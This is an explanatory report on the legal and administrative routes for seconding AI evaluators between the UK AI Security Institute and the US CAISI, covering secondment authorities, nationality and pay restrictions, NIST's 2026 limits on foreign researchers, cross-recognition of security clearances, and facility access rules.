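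A British secondee is less worrying because the UK would be paying their salary. US government lawyers have also long treated services as acceptable if the person agrees in writing beforehand never to claim payment for them. NIST could ask both the secondee and the British department to sign such a waiver. This would address the risk of a later claim for payment, but NIST would still need to identify a legal power to bring the person in.

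There is an exception for "emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property". Congress narrowed it in 1990 to exclude regular government work that could stop without putting life or property in imminent danger. Routine model testing wouldn't qualify. NIST would have a better case if an AI agent were attacking hospital networks and a British evaluator knew how to stop it, but planning a long secondment around this exception would be risky.

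The rules are much clearer for staff from American state and local governments. When they go on detail to a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, Title 5 of the U.S. Code treats them as federal employees for ethics rules, several criminal laws and liability for accidents. The federal agency and the state or local government can agree on how they are supervised. A British civil servant wouldn't get this status from the Act, so NIST and the British department would have to work out in advance which rules apply.

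NIST's guest researcher arrangements are probably the most practical way for UK staff to work at the US institute, subject to NIST's rules on foreign nationals. The Department of Commerce also describes a Joint Project Authority, which lets its bureaus work with nonprofits or "public organizations" on matters of mutual interest. The partners must share the costs fairly, the project must be essential to the department's mission, and the department must be unable to do it as well without the partner.

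A joint AI evaluation could meet those tests. Britain might pay the evaluator's salary while NIST supplied the office and computing power, and the evaluator would bring skills that CAISI lacked. But the Commerce guidance doesn't specify whether a foreign government counts as a public organisation. The department's General Law Division, which advises on these agreements, would have to settle that before anyone relied on one.

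Commerce's power to accept gifts is less promising because it covers property and cash, not a person's work. The department's export control and trade promotion bureaus can accept services under a separate law on cultural exchange, but the guidance's sample of legal authorities lists no similar power for NIST. Britain could instead offer cash to help CAISI hire an expert. The Secretary of Commerce would have to approve any gift worth $35,000 or more. The money also couldn't be payment for a benefit to Britain, which would be awkward if AISI expected to learn about American testing methods in return.

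A British expert seconded to CAISI would be more useful as a specialist than as a manager, because American agencies reserve "inherently governmental" functions for federal officials. These include setting policy, committing public money and directing federal employees. The rules mainly concern contractors, so NIST's lawyers would have to consider how they apply to a visiting foreign official. A secondee could probably design a test, run it and explain the results, because a federal employee could still decide what the US government does about them. It would be harder to justify letting the secondee lead a team of NIST staff or sign a testing agreement with an AI company.

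### Accepting an American expert in London

The British rules are mainly about how a department chooses people. Civil service jobs normally go to the best candidate in a fair and open competition, and an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces this. Under section 12 of the 2010 Act, the Commission can exempt an appointment if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten types of exemption, including one for secondments and another for highly specialist skills. AISI could therefore ask for a particular CAISI scientist without advertising a job.

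The secondment exemption also fits the American laws well. A NIST scientist on loan under either the 1948 or the 1961 law stays on NIST's payroll, as a secondee must, so neither government has to change its usual arrangements.

The Commission must approve an exemption in advance if the post is at or above the second pay band of the senior civil service (roughly director level) or has a salary at or above that band's minimum. The salary rule could apply to a technical specialist who manages nobody, because AISI's pay is high even below senior level. The process may be quicker for less senior secondees. Law Insider's *Inward secondment agreement template* (2020) states that secondments of up to two years are exempt from open competition, but the template is old, and AISI would need to check the two-year limit against the Commission's current rules.

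AISI has already persuaded the Civil Service Commission to speed up hiring for the institute, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024, AISI told the Commission that it wanted to recruit AI experts who were used to starting work about a week after applying. Its department argued that the team had an urgent task and needed skills that it couldn't find elsewhere in government.

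The Commission responded with "Class Approvals", agreeing in advance which kinds of roles AISI could fill and how it should select people, including through technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then recruit a small number of people within those limits, while the Commission monitored whether it followed them. The Commission later expanded the pilot, increased the department's allowance of exemptions and offered the same approach to other organisations.

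AISI used this system for some important jobs. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes a head of testing, whom AISI appointed for 24 months. This was a temporary civil service job rather than a loan, and the Commission's account of the scheme is about recruitment and doesn't cover secondees from foreign governments. The Commission was also describing its own success. Still, it has helped AISI recruit outsiders quickly, so it seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to borrowing an American for six months.

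Appointments by exception aren't especially rare either. The Civil Service Commission counted 4,498 in 2024–25, about 7% of recruits, compared with 56,194 appointments through open competition.

The Commission's records could also help show whether an exchange has taken place. It publishes the senior exemptions it approves each month, with names, job titles and lengths of appointment. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) counts secondments as exemptions even when the department has held an open competition. A senior American seconded to AISI should therefore normally appear in these lists, though a more junior, lower-paid evaluator might not.

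### What a memorandum can add

The 2024 memorandum doesn't give either government any new legal power. Neither it nor the 2025 technology deal can turn AI testing into foreign aid, lift the American ban on voluntary services or give NIST permission to spend money.

A memorandum can still make the existing powers easier to use. A British request for an evaluator, with a description of the skills needed, would show the State Department that Britain wants a specialist, as the 1948 law requires. If the two governments have already declared exchanges a priority, it is also easier to argue that a particular loan serves the US national interest. They could also agree on a standard form covering duties, costs and supervision, so their lawyers don't have to start again for each person.

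The governments may want some of these terms to be binding, especially a promise to repay a salary, and that could bring in further American procedures. The Department of Commerce's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (1992), an internal order, requires officials to send the text of a proposed international agreement to the department's General Counsel at least 60 days before signing. If the General Counsel decides that the agreement needs the State Department's approval, the text must go there at least 50 days before signing. Officials can miss the 60-day deadline in unusual circumstances if they explain why in writing, but they can't sign until the State Department has given any required approval.

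These procedures might not apply to a simple loan. Under the order, an international agreement is one that both sides intend to be legally binding, and the General Counsel also considers its political importance and how much money it involves. One evaluator's salary might be too small for the loan to qualify as an international agreement. The order also doesn't apply if another agency, such as the State Department, leads the negotiations.

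If the procedures do apply, getting a standard agreement approved before anyone needs it would help. Once the State Department has been consulted on a class of agreements, Commerce officials can send later agreements in that class to the General Counsel 30 days before signing instead of 60. This could shorten approval by about a month for each loan after the first.

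## Would a borrowed expert's nationality be a bar?

Nationality probably wouldn't stop a British evaluator from working at CAISI, or an American one from working at AISI, as long as their home institute kept employing and paying them. The strictest rules in both countries cover people the government hires, and a host government doesn't hire a secondee. An AISI employee who is neither British nor American would have more trouble, because AISI recruits from almost anywhere while NIST sorts its foreign visitors by citizenship.

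### US rules on hiring and paying foreigners

Most ordinary federal jobs belong to the "competitive service", which agencies fill through open competition. President Ford's *Executive Order 11935* (1976) limits these jobs to US citizens and nationals. The order lets the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, grant exceptions for temporary appointments, and for specific cases where hiring a foreigner is "necessary to promote the efficiency of the service".

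Agencies can also fill some jobs outside the competitive service. According to the Department of Commerce's *HR Bulletin FY07 071* (2023), the department, which oversees NIST, can give those jobs to non-citizens, but only if it complies with immigration law and with a ban on paying certain non-citizens. The pay ban is harder to avoid than Ford's order because it applies to jobs both inside and outside the competitive service, and its text gives no official the power to waive it.

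Congress renews the ban every year as section 704 of a spending act. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published the text for the 2026 financial year in January, and an act combining five of the year's twelve regular spending bills became law in early February, according to Compliance Alliance's *Became Law* (2026). An agency can't use public money to pay an officer or employee based in the continental United States unless that person:

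- is a US citizen
- is a permanent resident who is seeking citizenship
- has refugee status or asylum, and has declared an intention to become a permanent resident and then a citizen
- owes allegiance to the United States.

If an agency pays anyone else, the government can demand the money back.

The ban has several exceptions, but it no longer has one for citizens of allied countries. Congress created that exception in 1943 for nationals of America's wartime allies, and the State Department later kept a list of the countries that qualified, according to a Department of Justice legal opinion. The list included Canada but not Bangladesh. Britain would almost certainly have been on it, so under the old wording NIST could have paid a British scientist directly.

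The exception for emergencies has survived and covers temporary jobs "in the field service" for up to 60 days. Officials have traditionally used that phrase for offices outside an agency's headquarters, so it might fit CAISI's San Francisco office better than its Washington one. Another exception lets two departments employ foreign wildland firefighters for up to 120 days under an agreement with another country. That is closer to what the AI institutes would need, because it covers foreign specialists who come by arrangement between governments. Congress could write a similar exception for AI evaluators, but the 2026 text doesn't include one.

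The rule may soon get stricter. The White House's *General Provisions Government-Wide* (2026), part of the President's budget request for 2027, would allow agencies to pay only citizens and people who owe allegiance to the United States. Permanent residents and refugees would no longer qualify, although anyone already on the payroll could stay. The 60-day emergency exception would remain. Congress hasn't finished its spending bills for 2027, and the stopgap law funding the government expires on 11 December, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). Stopgap laws normally keep the previous year's conditions, so the 2026 list should still apply for now.

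None of this should affect a British secondee paid by the UK government, because the ban is on paying US government employees. The position is less clear if the US reimburses the UK for the salary. NIST would then be paying a government rather than a person, but a cautious lawyer might object that the money still ends up with the secondee.

A British scientist would have little chance of getting an ordinary job at CAISI. When NIST advertised for an AI research scientist there in December 2025, it stated "US Citizenship required". That requirement is stricter than the pay ban, under which a permanent resident seeking citizenship could have qualified.

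### How NIST admits foreign guest researchers

Guest researchers avoid both the citizenship rule and the pay ban because they work at NIST without becoming federal employees. In early 2026 about 500 of them were from abroad, according to a government official quoted in Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026).

For a secondee from AISI, the process would go roughly like this:

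1. A CAISI team decides that it wants the visitor, and a member of NIST's staff acts as sponsor.
2. The visitor discloses matters that could create a conflict of interest or a security risk, such as other jobs and sources of funding. NIST collects these disclosures from American guests as well as foreign ones. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, has reviewed how NIST does this and recommended improvements.
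3. NIST reviews the security risk. NIST's *Safeguarding International Science*, a framework that the agency revised in 2025, includes a matrix for deciding how risky a collaboration is and procedures for the review.
4. NIST and the visitor, and probably AISI as the employer, sign an agreement that covers the work and how long it will last.
5. NIST gives the visitor access to its buildings and systems until the agreement ends.

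A short agreement is enough for a six-month secondment. Until 2026, graduate students could stay for a whole PhD, and recent PhD graduates often stayed as long as their project needed them.

### The restrictions of 2026

NIST began to tighten this route in late January 2026, under its acting director, Craig Burkhardt. James Kushmerick, the head of one of its laboratories, discussed the new limits at a staff meeting on 4 February. Foreign graduate students and recent PhDs would get agreements of two years at most and could apply for one more, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. The acting director would have to approve every agreement personally. Team leaders would have to show that no qualified American was available before they took on a foreigner.

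The limits apply to UK nationals, although NIST planned to review them last. It would review researchers from "high risk" countries, including China, Russia and Iran, by 31 March and those from "medium risk" countries by 30 September. Reviews of researchers from "low risk" countries, which include the members of the Five Eyes and the G7, would finish by 31 December. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) lists the UK as "low risk". NIST scientists also told the magazine that they understood the limits to cover permanent residents of the US.

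It is unclear how much of this took effect. By late February, scientists at NIST still hadn't seen anything in writing, although someone had moved the end dates of foreigners' agreements earlier in NIST's databases. House Democrats Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney wrote to Burkhardt on 19 February to ask whether the policy existed and how anyone could appeal. They asked for a briefing by 25 February and had heard nothing by the end of that day. One NIST physicist said senior managers told staff on 24 February that the decisions weren't final.

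In March, Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) quoted an email in which Burkhardt wrote that NIST was "currently reviewing its research security protocols", so the rules could change again. At a hearing on 5 March, a senator had asked Arvind Raman, then the nominee for director, about the restrictions. Raman has since taken over the agency, but no final version of the policy appears to be public.

Even the strictest reported limits would allow a secondment, since a six-month stay is well under the three-year cap. The cap may not even cover an experienced evaluator, since Boulder Reporting Lab describes it as a limit on students and recent PhDs. Physics Today describes it more broadly and counts 11 senior scientists from the University of Maryland among those it would affect.

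The need for the director's personal approval matters more, because it adds a step that a sponsor can't speed up. It might be less of an obstacle at CAISI than elsewhere in NIST. While Raman was also running the centre, the person approving the agreement would have been the one who wanted the help. If CAISI must show that no American could do the job, it has a good argument, because it would want the visitor partly for their knowledge of AISI's methods.

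### Who can work in the British civil service

Britain also restricts who can work for its government, but less tightly. The Cabinet Office's *Annex A* (2023) sets out the civil service nationality rules, which start from a general ban on employing "aliens" under the Act of Settlement of 1700 and a 1919 law. An alien is anyone who isn't a British, Irish or Commonwealth citizen or a "British protected person", a rare status left over from the empire. So an Indian or a Canadian can join the civil service, but an American normally can't. Citizens of European Union countries, and some others, qualify if they have certain residence rights, which mostly date from before the end of 2020.

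About a quarter of posts are open only to UK nationals, judging by the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment*, which puts the share open to Commonwealth and European citizens at about 75%. All posts in the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ are automatically reserved for UK nationals. A minister can also reserve a post if its holder would see intelligence from those agencies, or other information that could damage national security if it leaked.

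AISI isn't an intelligence agency, so the automatic rule doesn't cover its posts. But it works closely with the security services, and ministers could reserve any AISI job that involves reading the services' material. Annex A allows no exceptions for reserved posts, so an American couldn't fill one. It isn't publicly known whether ministers have reserved any posts at AISI.

For other posts, the *Aliens’ Employment Act 1955* lets the minister responsible exempt a particular foreigner from the ban by issuing a certificate. The minister can do this if no suitably qualified British person is available, or if the foreigner has "exceptional qualifications or experience" for the job. The second test would suit an AI evaluator, because AISI wouldn't have to prove that nobody in Britain could do the work. The minister can also issue a certificate for a class of jobs when there aren't enough qualified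 British candidates. Each certificate needs the consent of the Minister for the Civil Service and lasts five years, after which the minister can issue a new one.

AISI probably relies on a certificate of this broader kind. Its *Careers* page says it can hire "almost all nationalities" for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other roles must meet the normal nationality rules. A certificate that covered only technical jobs would explain the difference, although AISI doesn't mention one.

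The government must give Parliament a yearly list of these certificates, with the number of foreigners working under them. Someone looking for evidence of an American at AISI could start there, but the list wouldn't distinguish secondees from ordinary recruits and might leave secondees out altogether.

### Do these rules cover a secondee?

An American seconded from NIST would not become a British civil servant. Civil Service Careers defines an inward secondee as someone who "remains an employee of the external organisation", and Annex A describes its rules as covering eligibility for employment in the civil service. On that reading, the nationality rules don't apply to the secondee.

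This is open to doubt because the 1955 Act refers to an alien "employed in any civil capacity under the Crown", which a lawyer could stretch to cover someone who takes daily instructions from a British manager, whoever pays them. The Civil Service Commission also treats secondments as a kind of appointment, since it has a standard exemption for them from open competition. The Welsh Government (2026), whose staff belong to the same civil service, requires hosts to make sure that secondees are eligible, and Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026) tells secondees to expect "pre-appointment checks". Neither document settles whether a foreign government's employee has to pass the nationality test.

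The first reading seems better, because the ban is about whom the Crown employs. The answer may not matter much for technical work. Even if the rules cover secondees, the certificate that AISI probably uses for its own foreign engineers might also cover an American visitor, and if it didn't, the minister could issue an individual one.

The question matters more for non-technical work, because AISI doesn't offer those jobs to all nationalities. If NIST wanted to lend AISI an American who negotiates testing agreements with AI companies, AISI's lawyers would have to decide whether a secondee needs a certificate. AISI could ask the Cabinet Office about this before it had anyone in mind. According to the *Civil Service Nationality Rules privacy notice*, officials there already advise departments on eligibility and handle certificates.

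### Three people who might go

British nationality wouldn't bar someone AISI wants to send to Washington, but it would give NIST several chances to delay or refuse. NIST can't give a British citizen an ordinary job or pay their salary unless they also hold US citizenship or qualify in one of the other ways Congress allows. They can still go as a guest researcher on AISI's payroll. They would need a sponsor, a security review and possibly the director's approval, though Britain's place in the low-risk group should help with the review. They probably wouldn't need the H-1B visa that foreigners use for skilled jobs with American employers, so CAISI should avoid the new $100,000 fee that goes with it.

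An American evaluator whom NIST sends to London has an easier time. The 1948 law on lending specialists covers them, and an American already leads AISI's red team. Their nationality would be a bar only if AISI needed them in a post reserved for UK nationals. Vetting could still delay them if they haven't lived in Britain recently.

Suppose AISI's best cyber evaluator is an Indian citizen, and CAISI asks for that person by name. Their nationality hardly matters in London. India belongs to the Commonwealth, so they can take even a non-technical job at AISI if the post isn't reserved. NIST, though, would treat them as an Indian researcher rather than a British official. India would probably fall into the medium-risk group because it belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor the G7. The sponsor would find it harder to persuade the director, even though the British government employs the visitor and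 vouches for them.

The outcome for a third-country national would depend heavily on the country. Under the reported groupings, an Australian or French citizen should fare about as well as a Briton. A Chinese citizen would be in the high-risk group, and CAISI might decide not to ask. It is unclear how NIST would treat a dual national, such as someone with British and Russian citizenship. A US order of June 2026 on foreign nationals' access to AI models could also limit what any of these visitors worked on.

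This makes AISI's pool of lendable experts smaller than its technical team. AISI doesn't appear to publish the nationalities of its staff, so outsiders can't tell by how much. Its open recruitment helps it compete for scarce experts, but it also means some of its hires are harder to send to Washington. If CAISI needs one of them, the two institutes may do better to arrange remote help or send an American to London.

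CAISI is less likely to have this problem when it lends staff. If it requires citizenship for its other jobs, as it did for the research scientist job, all its staff are American. The main exception is its foreign guest researchers, whom NIST may have no power to lend.

### The security case and the cost in talent

Governments have good reason to care who sees this work. Someone who tests AI models learns which tricks defeat their safeguards and what the most capable models can do to a computer network, and a foreign intelligence service would want to know both. The British rules are based on the idea that some posts need a "special allegiance to the Crown", and American officials have argued along similar lines. NIST told Boulder Reporting Lab that its changes were meant to ensure foreign researchers were useful to its mission while "minimizing risk to the nation". At a House hearing shortly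 before the changes, Republican representative Rich McCormick warned that the US risked "educating our competitors" by training scientists who then went home to China.

That worry applies much less to an evaluator on loan from the British government, which already employs the person, shares intelligence with the US and has tested AI models jointly with CAISI. The loan is partly meant to let visitors take home what they learn. Citizenship is also a crude measure of risk, because it is quick to check but doesn't show NIST how someone has behaved. An Indian evaluator whom the British government has vetted may be a safer guest than a British student whom nobody has vetted.

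The loss of talent is easier to see, although most of the evidence comes from physicists who spoke anonymously and opposed the policy. One told Boulder Reporting Lab that more than half of the students and recent PhDs in their group were foreigners, all of whom were planning to leave. An outside researcher told Physics Today that some group leaders were losing eight or more people. A senior NIST scientist said superiors had advised hiring an American, having the foreigner train them and then letting the foreigner go. These are early accounts from quantum and measurement research, and nobody appears to have measured what NIST ultimately lost. In its first public statement, NIST defended the policy as a way to safeguard American science but didn't address the scientists' concerns about its effects, as Boulder Reporting Lab noted.

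CAISI is less able than the physics laboratories to turn people away. In 2026 NIST advertised for a manager for the centre's partnerships with AI companies, using special hiring powers for occupations in which it has "a severe shortage of candidates". Kushmerick had told Congress a few weeks before the new limits that quantum science also lacked "enough domestic or even international talent". A loan from AISI would ease such a shortage for only a few months, but Congress wouldn't have to change the pay ban, and the visitor would go home afterwards.

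## Does a security clearance from one country count in the other?

The UK and the US can each accept the other's security clearance as proof that the holder passed vetting at home, but the clearance doesn't entitle the holder to see the host country's secrets. The host still has to decide that the secondee needs a particular piece of information, and whoever owns the information has to agree to share it.

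Much of the two institutes' work appears to be unclassified, so some secondees may not need a clearance. They would still have to pass checks before entering the building or using the network.

### The levels in each country

The UK has a basic employment check, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), and three main levels of clearance above it. The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) is for people who work near public figures at risk, enter certain sensitive sites unescorted or handle information that terrorists would want. The Security Check (SC) is for regular access to SECRET material, and Developed Vetting (DV) for regular access to TOP SECRET material. The UK government's *National security vetting* lists the checks for each level.

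In the US, the lowest level is for "public trust" jobs, whose holders could damage confidence in the government but not national security. Secret and Top Secret clearances come next. Compartmented intelligence, which an agency restricts to a short list of people, usually to protect a source or method, requires separate permission on top of the clearance.

| Level | Main checks | Usual residence | Latest official time |
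|---|---|---|---|
| UK baseline (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, job history, convictions the person must still disclose | No fixed period | None published |
| UK Counter-Terrorist Check | Baseline, plus a questionnaire, full criminal record and MI5 records | About 3 years in the UK | Target: 85% within 25 days |
| UK Security Check | The same, plus credit history | About 5 years in the UK | Same target; about a month on average in 2021 |
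| UK Developed Vetting | The same, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | About 10 years in the UK | Target: 85% within 95 days; typically 3–6 months in 2021 |
| US public trust | Criminal, credit and job records, with more checks for high-risk posts | No general minimum for citizens | 57 days (moderate risk) or 82 days (high risk) for the investigation alone |
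| US Secret | Similar records, plus questions about foreign ties and loyalty | No general minimum for citizens | 85 days |
| US Top Secret | The same, plus interviews with the applicant and people who know them | No general minimum for citizens | 148 days |
| US compartmented access | Usually Top Secret vetting, plus approval under the rules for that material | As for Top Secret | None published |

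Departments commonly apply the British residence periods as rules of thumb. The British times are less certain than the American ones. The targets come from *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) by the NAO, Parliament's spending watchdog, which found that the vetting agency, UKSV, had been missing them since 2021. The 2021 times come from the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), which describes them as approximate minimums.

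Ministers now report that UKSV is meeting its targets, but they don't publish average clearance times. When an MP asked in November 2025 for the latest average at each level, the Cabinet Office minister replied only that the agency was on target (Jarvis, 2025, *Vetting*). In April 2026, Jarvis added that the government doesn't disclose detailed performance data (Jarvis, 2026, *Defence*). *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?* gives a figure for the Home Office's own applicants, 75% of whose clearances take no more than 38 days, but doesn't break it down by level.

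The American figures are from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. The times for Secret and Top Secret run from the first paperwork to the final decision and cover the fastest 90% of cases from January to March 2026. The Top Secret figure had fallen from 220 days in the summer of 2025 but was still about twice the 75-day target. The investigation times cover all cases from April to June and combine public trust jobs with clearances at the same level of risk.

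Staff of defence contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, reported average waits of 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret in 2026, across all cases. More than half of that time came after the investigation, while officials assessed the results. A CAISI scientist is a federal employee, so the council's figures are a better guide to how long one would wait. Even those figures need some caution, because GAO has found errors in the government's clearance statistics for 2024, some caused by a calculation mistake.

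### Need to know and permission to share

President Clinton set the main American rules in *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995). Before seeing classified information, a person must pass vetting, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", meaning that they require that specific information to do official work. Whoever holds the information has to check that need before sharing it, and should challenge requests that look unfounded.

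Suppose a British evaluator with Developed Vetting joins CAISI to test how well a Chinese model attacks networks. They might need a classified description of a hacking technique to build a realistic test. They probably wouldn't need a report on how American spies learned about the Chinese company's next model, though both documents might have the same classification.

The information must also be releasable to the other country. American officials mark some documents "NOFORN", which means that no foreign national may see them. Others list the countries with which officials can share them. A British secondee could therefore have to leave the room for part of a meeting, even with a clearance equivalent to that of their American colleagues.

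The British rules are similar. The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) sets five conditions for giving a partner British secrets:

- there is a business reason for sharing them
- the recipient needs to know
- the originator has agreed in advance
- the partner is able and willing to protect them
- the two sides have agreed how it will do so.

The originator's consent is probably the hardest of these for the institutes to arrange. AISI would need GCHQ's permission to show a GCHQ report to an American visitor, and GCHQ might agree, supply a shorter version or refuse. CAISI would face the same problem with a report from an American intelligence agency.

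Access to compartmented intelligence requires another approval. Under the 1995 order, the head of the agency that created a restricted programme sets the procedures for access. The exception was most programmes about intelligence sources and methods, for which the director of central intelligence set the procedures, a role since taken over by the director of national intelligence. NIST couldn't promise a secondee this access when arranging the loan.

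### How one government confirms a clearance to the other

The two governments exchange classified information under a General Security Agreement of 14 April 1961. The agreement's exact terms are hard to check. According to a parliamentary exchange between Key and Spellar (2000), the agreement was classified at the time, and the two governments were discussing whether to release it.

In a 2011 diplomatic note to the British embassy, the US State Department wrote that employees with British clearances "may be given access" to classified American defence articles, in line with the 1961 agreement. The note covers military equipment and technical data, so it doesn't guarantee the same access for AI testing. But a separate UK–US cooperation agreement published by the UK government also applies the 1961 rules to classified information exchanged under it, so the rules aren't limited to one military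 programme.

For a British evaluator going to CAISI, the process would probably go like this:

1. AISI's department confirms that the evaluator has a valid SC or DV. SC covers another country's secrets up to SECRET, and DV covers TOP SECRET. A Counter-Terrorist Check or the baseline check doesn't count for this purpose.
2. The department's security staff send the details to their American counterparts. The evaluator can't just turn up with a certificate.
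3. The American security office approves the visit. British contractors generally have to apply 20 working days ahead for visits of this kind, although officials may have a quicker route.
4. CAISI confirms what the evaluator needs to know, and the owners of that information agree to release it.
5. The evaluator attends a security briefing and signs whatever undertakings the host requires.

The British guidance for contractors and staff of international bodies includes a standard form that a foreign security authority can send to the Cabinet Office to check someone's clearance. That guidance excludes civil servants, so AISI's department would have to arrange confirmation of its own staff's clearances. An American going to London would need US security officials to confirm their clearance.

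This confirmation can replace a new background investigation. According to the UK government, the usual international practice is for a person's own country to do the vetting, though the host country occasionally does it. This makes sense because the home government has the person's police, tax and employment records. A Briton with a valid DV shouldn't have to wait months for a US investigation.

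But US agencies don't have to accept a British DV. The 1995 order requires them to recognise each other's vetting decisions, but only those made under the order, which excludes a British DV. CAISI would be relying on the agreement between the governments and on the judgement of American security officials.

The order's definition of an "employee" could also cause a legal problem, because it includes anyone "detailed or assigned to" an agency. As a rule, only US citizens can get a clearance as employees. If NIST's lawyers decided that a British secondee was an employee, the secondee would need special permission as a non-citizen. If they treated the secondee as a British official receiving information under the 1961 agreement, the British clearance should be enough. The second view fits better with a loan in which Britain remains the employer, but a secondee who takes daily instructions from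 CAISI could seem to be "assigned" to it. The two governments should agree on which view applies before the person travels.

### Experts without a clearance the host can use

Section 2.6 of the order lets an agency grant a non-citizen limited access if there are "compelling reasons", the person has special expertise and the access is for a specific project. The person can't see anything more highly classified than the US would release to their country of citizenship. Investigators must also be able to check the last ten years of the person's life. The head of the agency, or a designated senior official, can make exceptions to these requirements if doing so furthers substantial national security interests.

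DCSA, the Pentagon agency that does most federal background investigations, describes in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* how this works under the rules for companies with classified contracts. It calls the permission a Limited Access Authorization, which can go no higher than Secret, covers one programme or project and ends when the work does. It isn't a clearance, so the holder can't take it to another job.

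A specialist who knows how to test one kind of attack could meet the "special expertise" condition. The limit on releasable information would hardly matter for a British citizen, since the US shares a great deal with Britain. But under the order the limit depends on citizenship rather than employer, so the Indian citizen whom AISI employs could see only what the US would release to India, even if Britain had given them an SC.

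Britain has a related rule for secrets it receives from other countries. A non-British employee usually needs the supplying country's written approval to see material at CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET. Dual nationals with a British passport can see it without this approval if there is no conflict of loyalty. At TOP SECRET, access is likely to be limited to people who hold only the nationality of one of the countries in the agreement.

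Length of residence is the more common problem in Britain. Vetting staff rely heavily on British police, credit and MI5 records, which contain little about someone who arrived last year. The guidance on international vetting says cases may take longer if an applicant lacks "sufficient UK residency", so a short stay in Britain can mean delay rather than refusal. The guidance is stricter about foreigners who work for British contractors on NATO contracts, who must have lived in the UK continuously for the past five years before the government will consider vetting them.

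AISI's foreign recruits could therefore be useful in London long before they can get an SC. If one of them were the best person to send to CAISI, the secondment would have to be for unclassified work.

If an American secondee to AISI already has a Secret or Top Secret clearance, Britain can get round the residence problem by asking the US to confirm it. If they don't, Part 4 of the American order lets bodies such as the FBI and the State Department carry out checks in the US at a foreign government's request, with the person's consent. British officials could use the results when deciding whether to clear the person. That would still take time, and CAISI staff who do only unclassified work may well have no existing clearance.

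The British government refuses "speculative" requests for clearance, and the American order bans clearances beyond what an agency needs. So the institutes can't simply vet a pool of evaluators for future secondments, but they can keep a list of people who already have a clearance for their ordinary jobs.

### Starting before vetting ends

In exceptional circumstances, the US can grant someone temporary access to classified information while their initial investigation is under way. Security officials must justify the access, limit it to particular categories of information the person needs for the work, and withdraw it at once if the final decision is unfavourable. Someone who already has a clearance can also get access to a higher level for up to 180 days, to meet a need that officials don't expect to recur.

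These rules help Americans much more than British secondees. The order's exception for temporary access seems to relax the requirement for a finished investigation but not the one for citizenship. It is also unclear whether Britain would accept an American's temporary clearance as the basis for a loan.

Many federal workers start on a "preliminary determination", an early decision based on forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. It lets them begin work but doesn't by itself let them read classified documents. These decisions took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk jobs and 24 for high-risk ones in April to June 2026. About 80% of workers can start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter.

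The closest British equivalent is an exception within the baseline check. Someone who has passed only that check can see SECRET material under supervision in exceptional cases, if the security team authorises it in writing. An American who arrived for an urgent test could perhaps read one necessary document this way while a colleague sat with them, if the document's owner agreed to share it with the US. The exception wouldn't be practical for six months of classified work.

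### Which work needs a clearance

The evaluations that NIST assigns to CAISI are unclassified, which suggests a British secondee could help design tests, run them and read the transcripts without a clearance. The institutes also published their Kimi K3 results, so at least some joint testing can be open.

Job adverts are less helpful. NIST's advert for a CAISI research scientist requires citizenship, but so do many federal jobs that don't need a clearance. Neither institute appears to publish how many of its posts need one.

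AISI also does some of its work openly, such as the red-teaming it showed a reporter. All its civil servants need the baseline check, because everyone with access to government assets does.

AISI's work with Britain's security agencies is more likely to need SC or DV clearance. An evaluator might need classified intelligence to judge whether a model's attack resembles what a hostile state can already do. At CAISI, the equivalent might be a secret assessment of a Chinese laboratory.

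Some projects could become classified partway through. A test might begin with public questions about biology and end with a model producing a workable method for making a pathogen. Officials could then classify the result, and an uncleared secondee who had helped produce it might lose access to the rest of the project. The institutes could reduce this risk by lending people for tests with a clear scope and agreeing beforehand what happens if the results become classified.

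### Buildings, networks and unclassified files

An uncleared British secondee to CAISI would still have to meet the US Department of Commerce's rules on access by foreigners. The department's *Foreign Access Management Program* (2021) applies to all its bureaus, including NIST. It divides foreigners into visitors, who have access for up to 14 days in any 12 months, and guests, who have access for longer.

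The US Department of Commerce's *Foreign Access Management* requires the American sponsor to give only 24 hours' notice for a visitor, who must be escorted or observed throughout. For a guest, the sponsor must give 30 days' notice, a senior official at the bureau must endorse the request as a benefit to its mission, and the security office makes the final decision.

Guests also go through a background check, which includes FBI fingerprint and terrorism checks and a check of their immigration status. The department asks for a fuller investigation of anyone who has lived in the US for at least three of the past five years. The order makes no exception for people with a British clearance, so a Briton with DV could have permission to read a Top Secret report and still be waiting for a badge. The order allows agreements with allies to affect the checks only at American facilities abroad.

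The length of the secondment affects which badge the secondee can get. Guests with access for more than 179 days can receive a federal identity card once they have passed the background check. The card lets them move around their own work area without an escort during office hours. Guests on shorter stays get whatever temporary badge the bureau issues, and they generally need an escort or constant observation. A six-month secondment, which is just over the threshold, might therefore be easier to run than one of 170 days, since CAISI wouldn't have to find someone to watch the visitor all day.

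Remote help can also count towards the 14 days. The department adds up time spent in its buildings, on its non-public activities and logged in to its non-public systems. An AISI evaluator who used a non-public NIST system from London for three weeks would count as a guest. But the rules exclude work that a foreign body does in its own country under a memorandum of understanding. The institutes can therefore run parallel tests under the 2024 memorandum without putting every British participant through the guest process, as long as each side uses its own systems.

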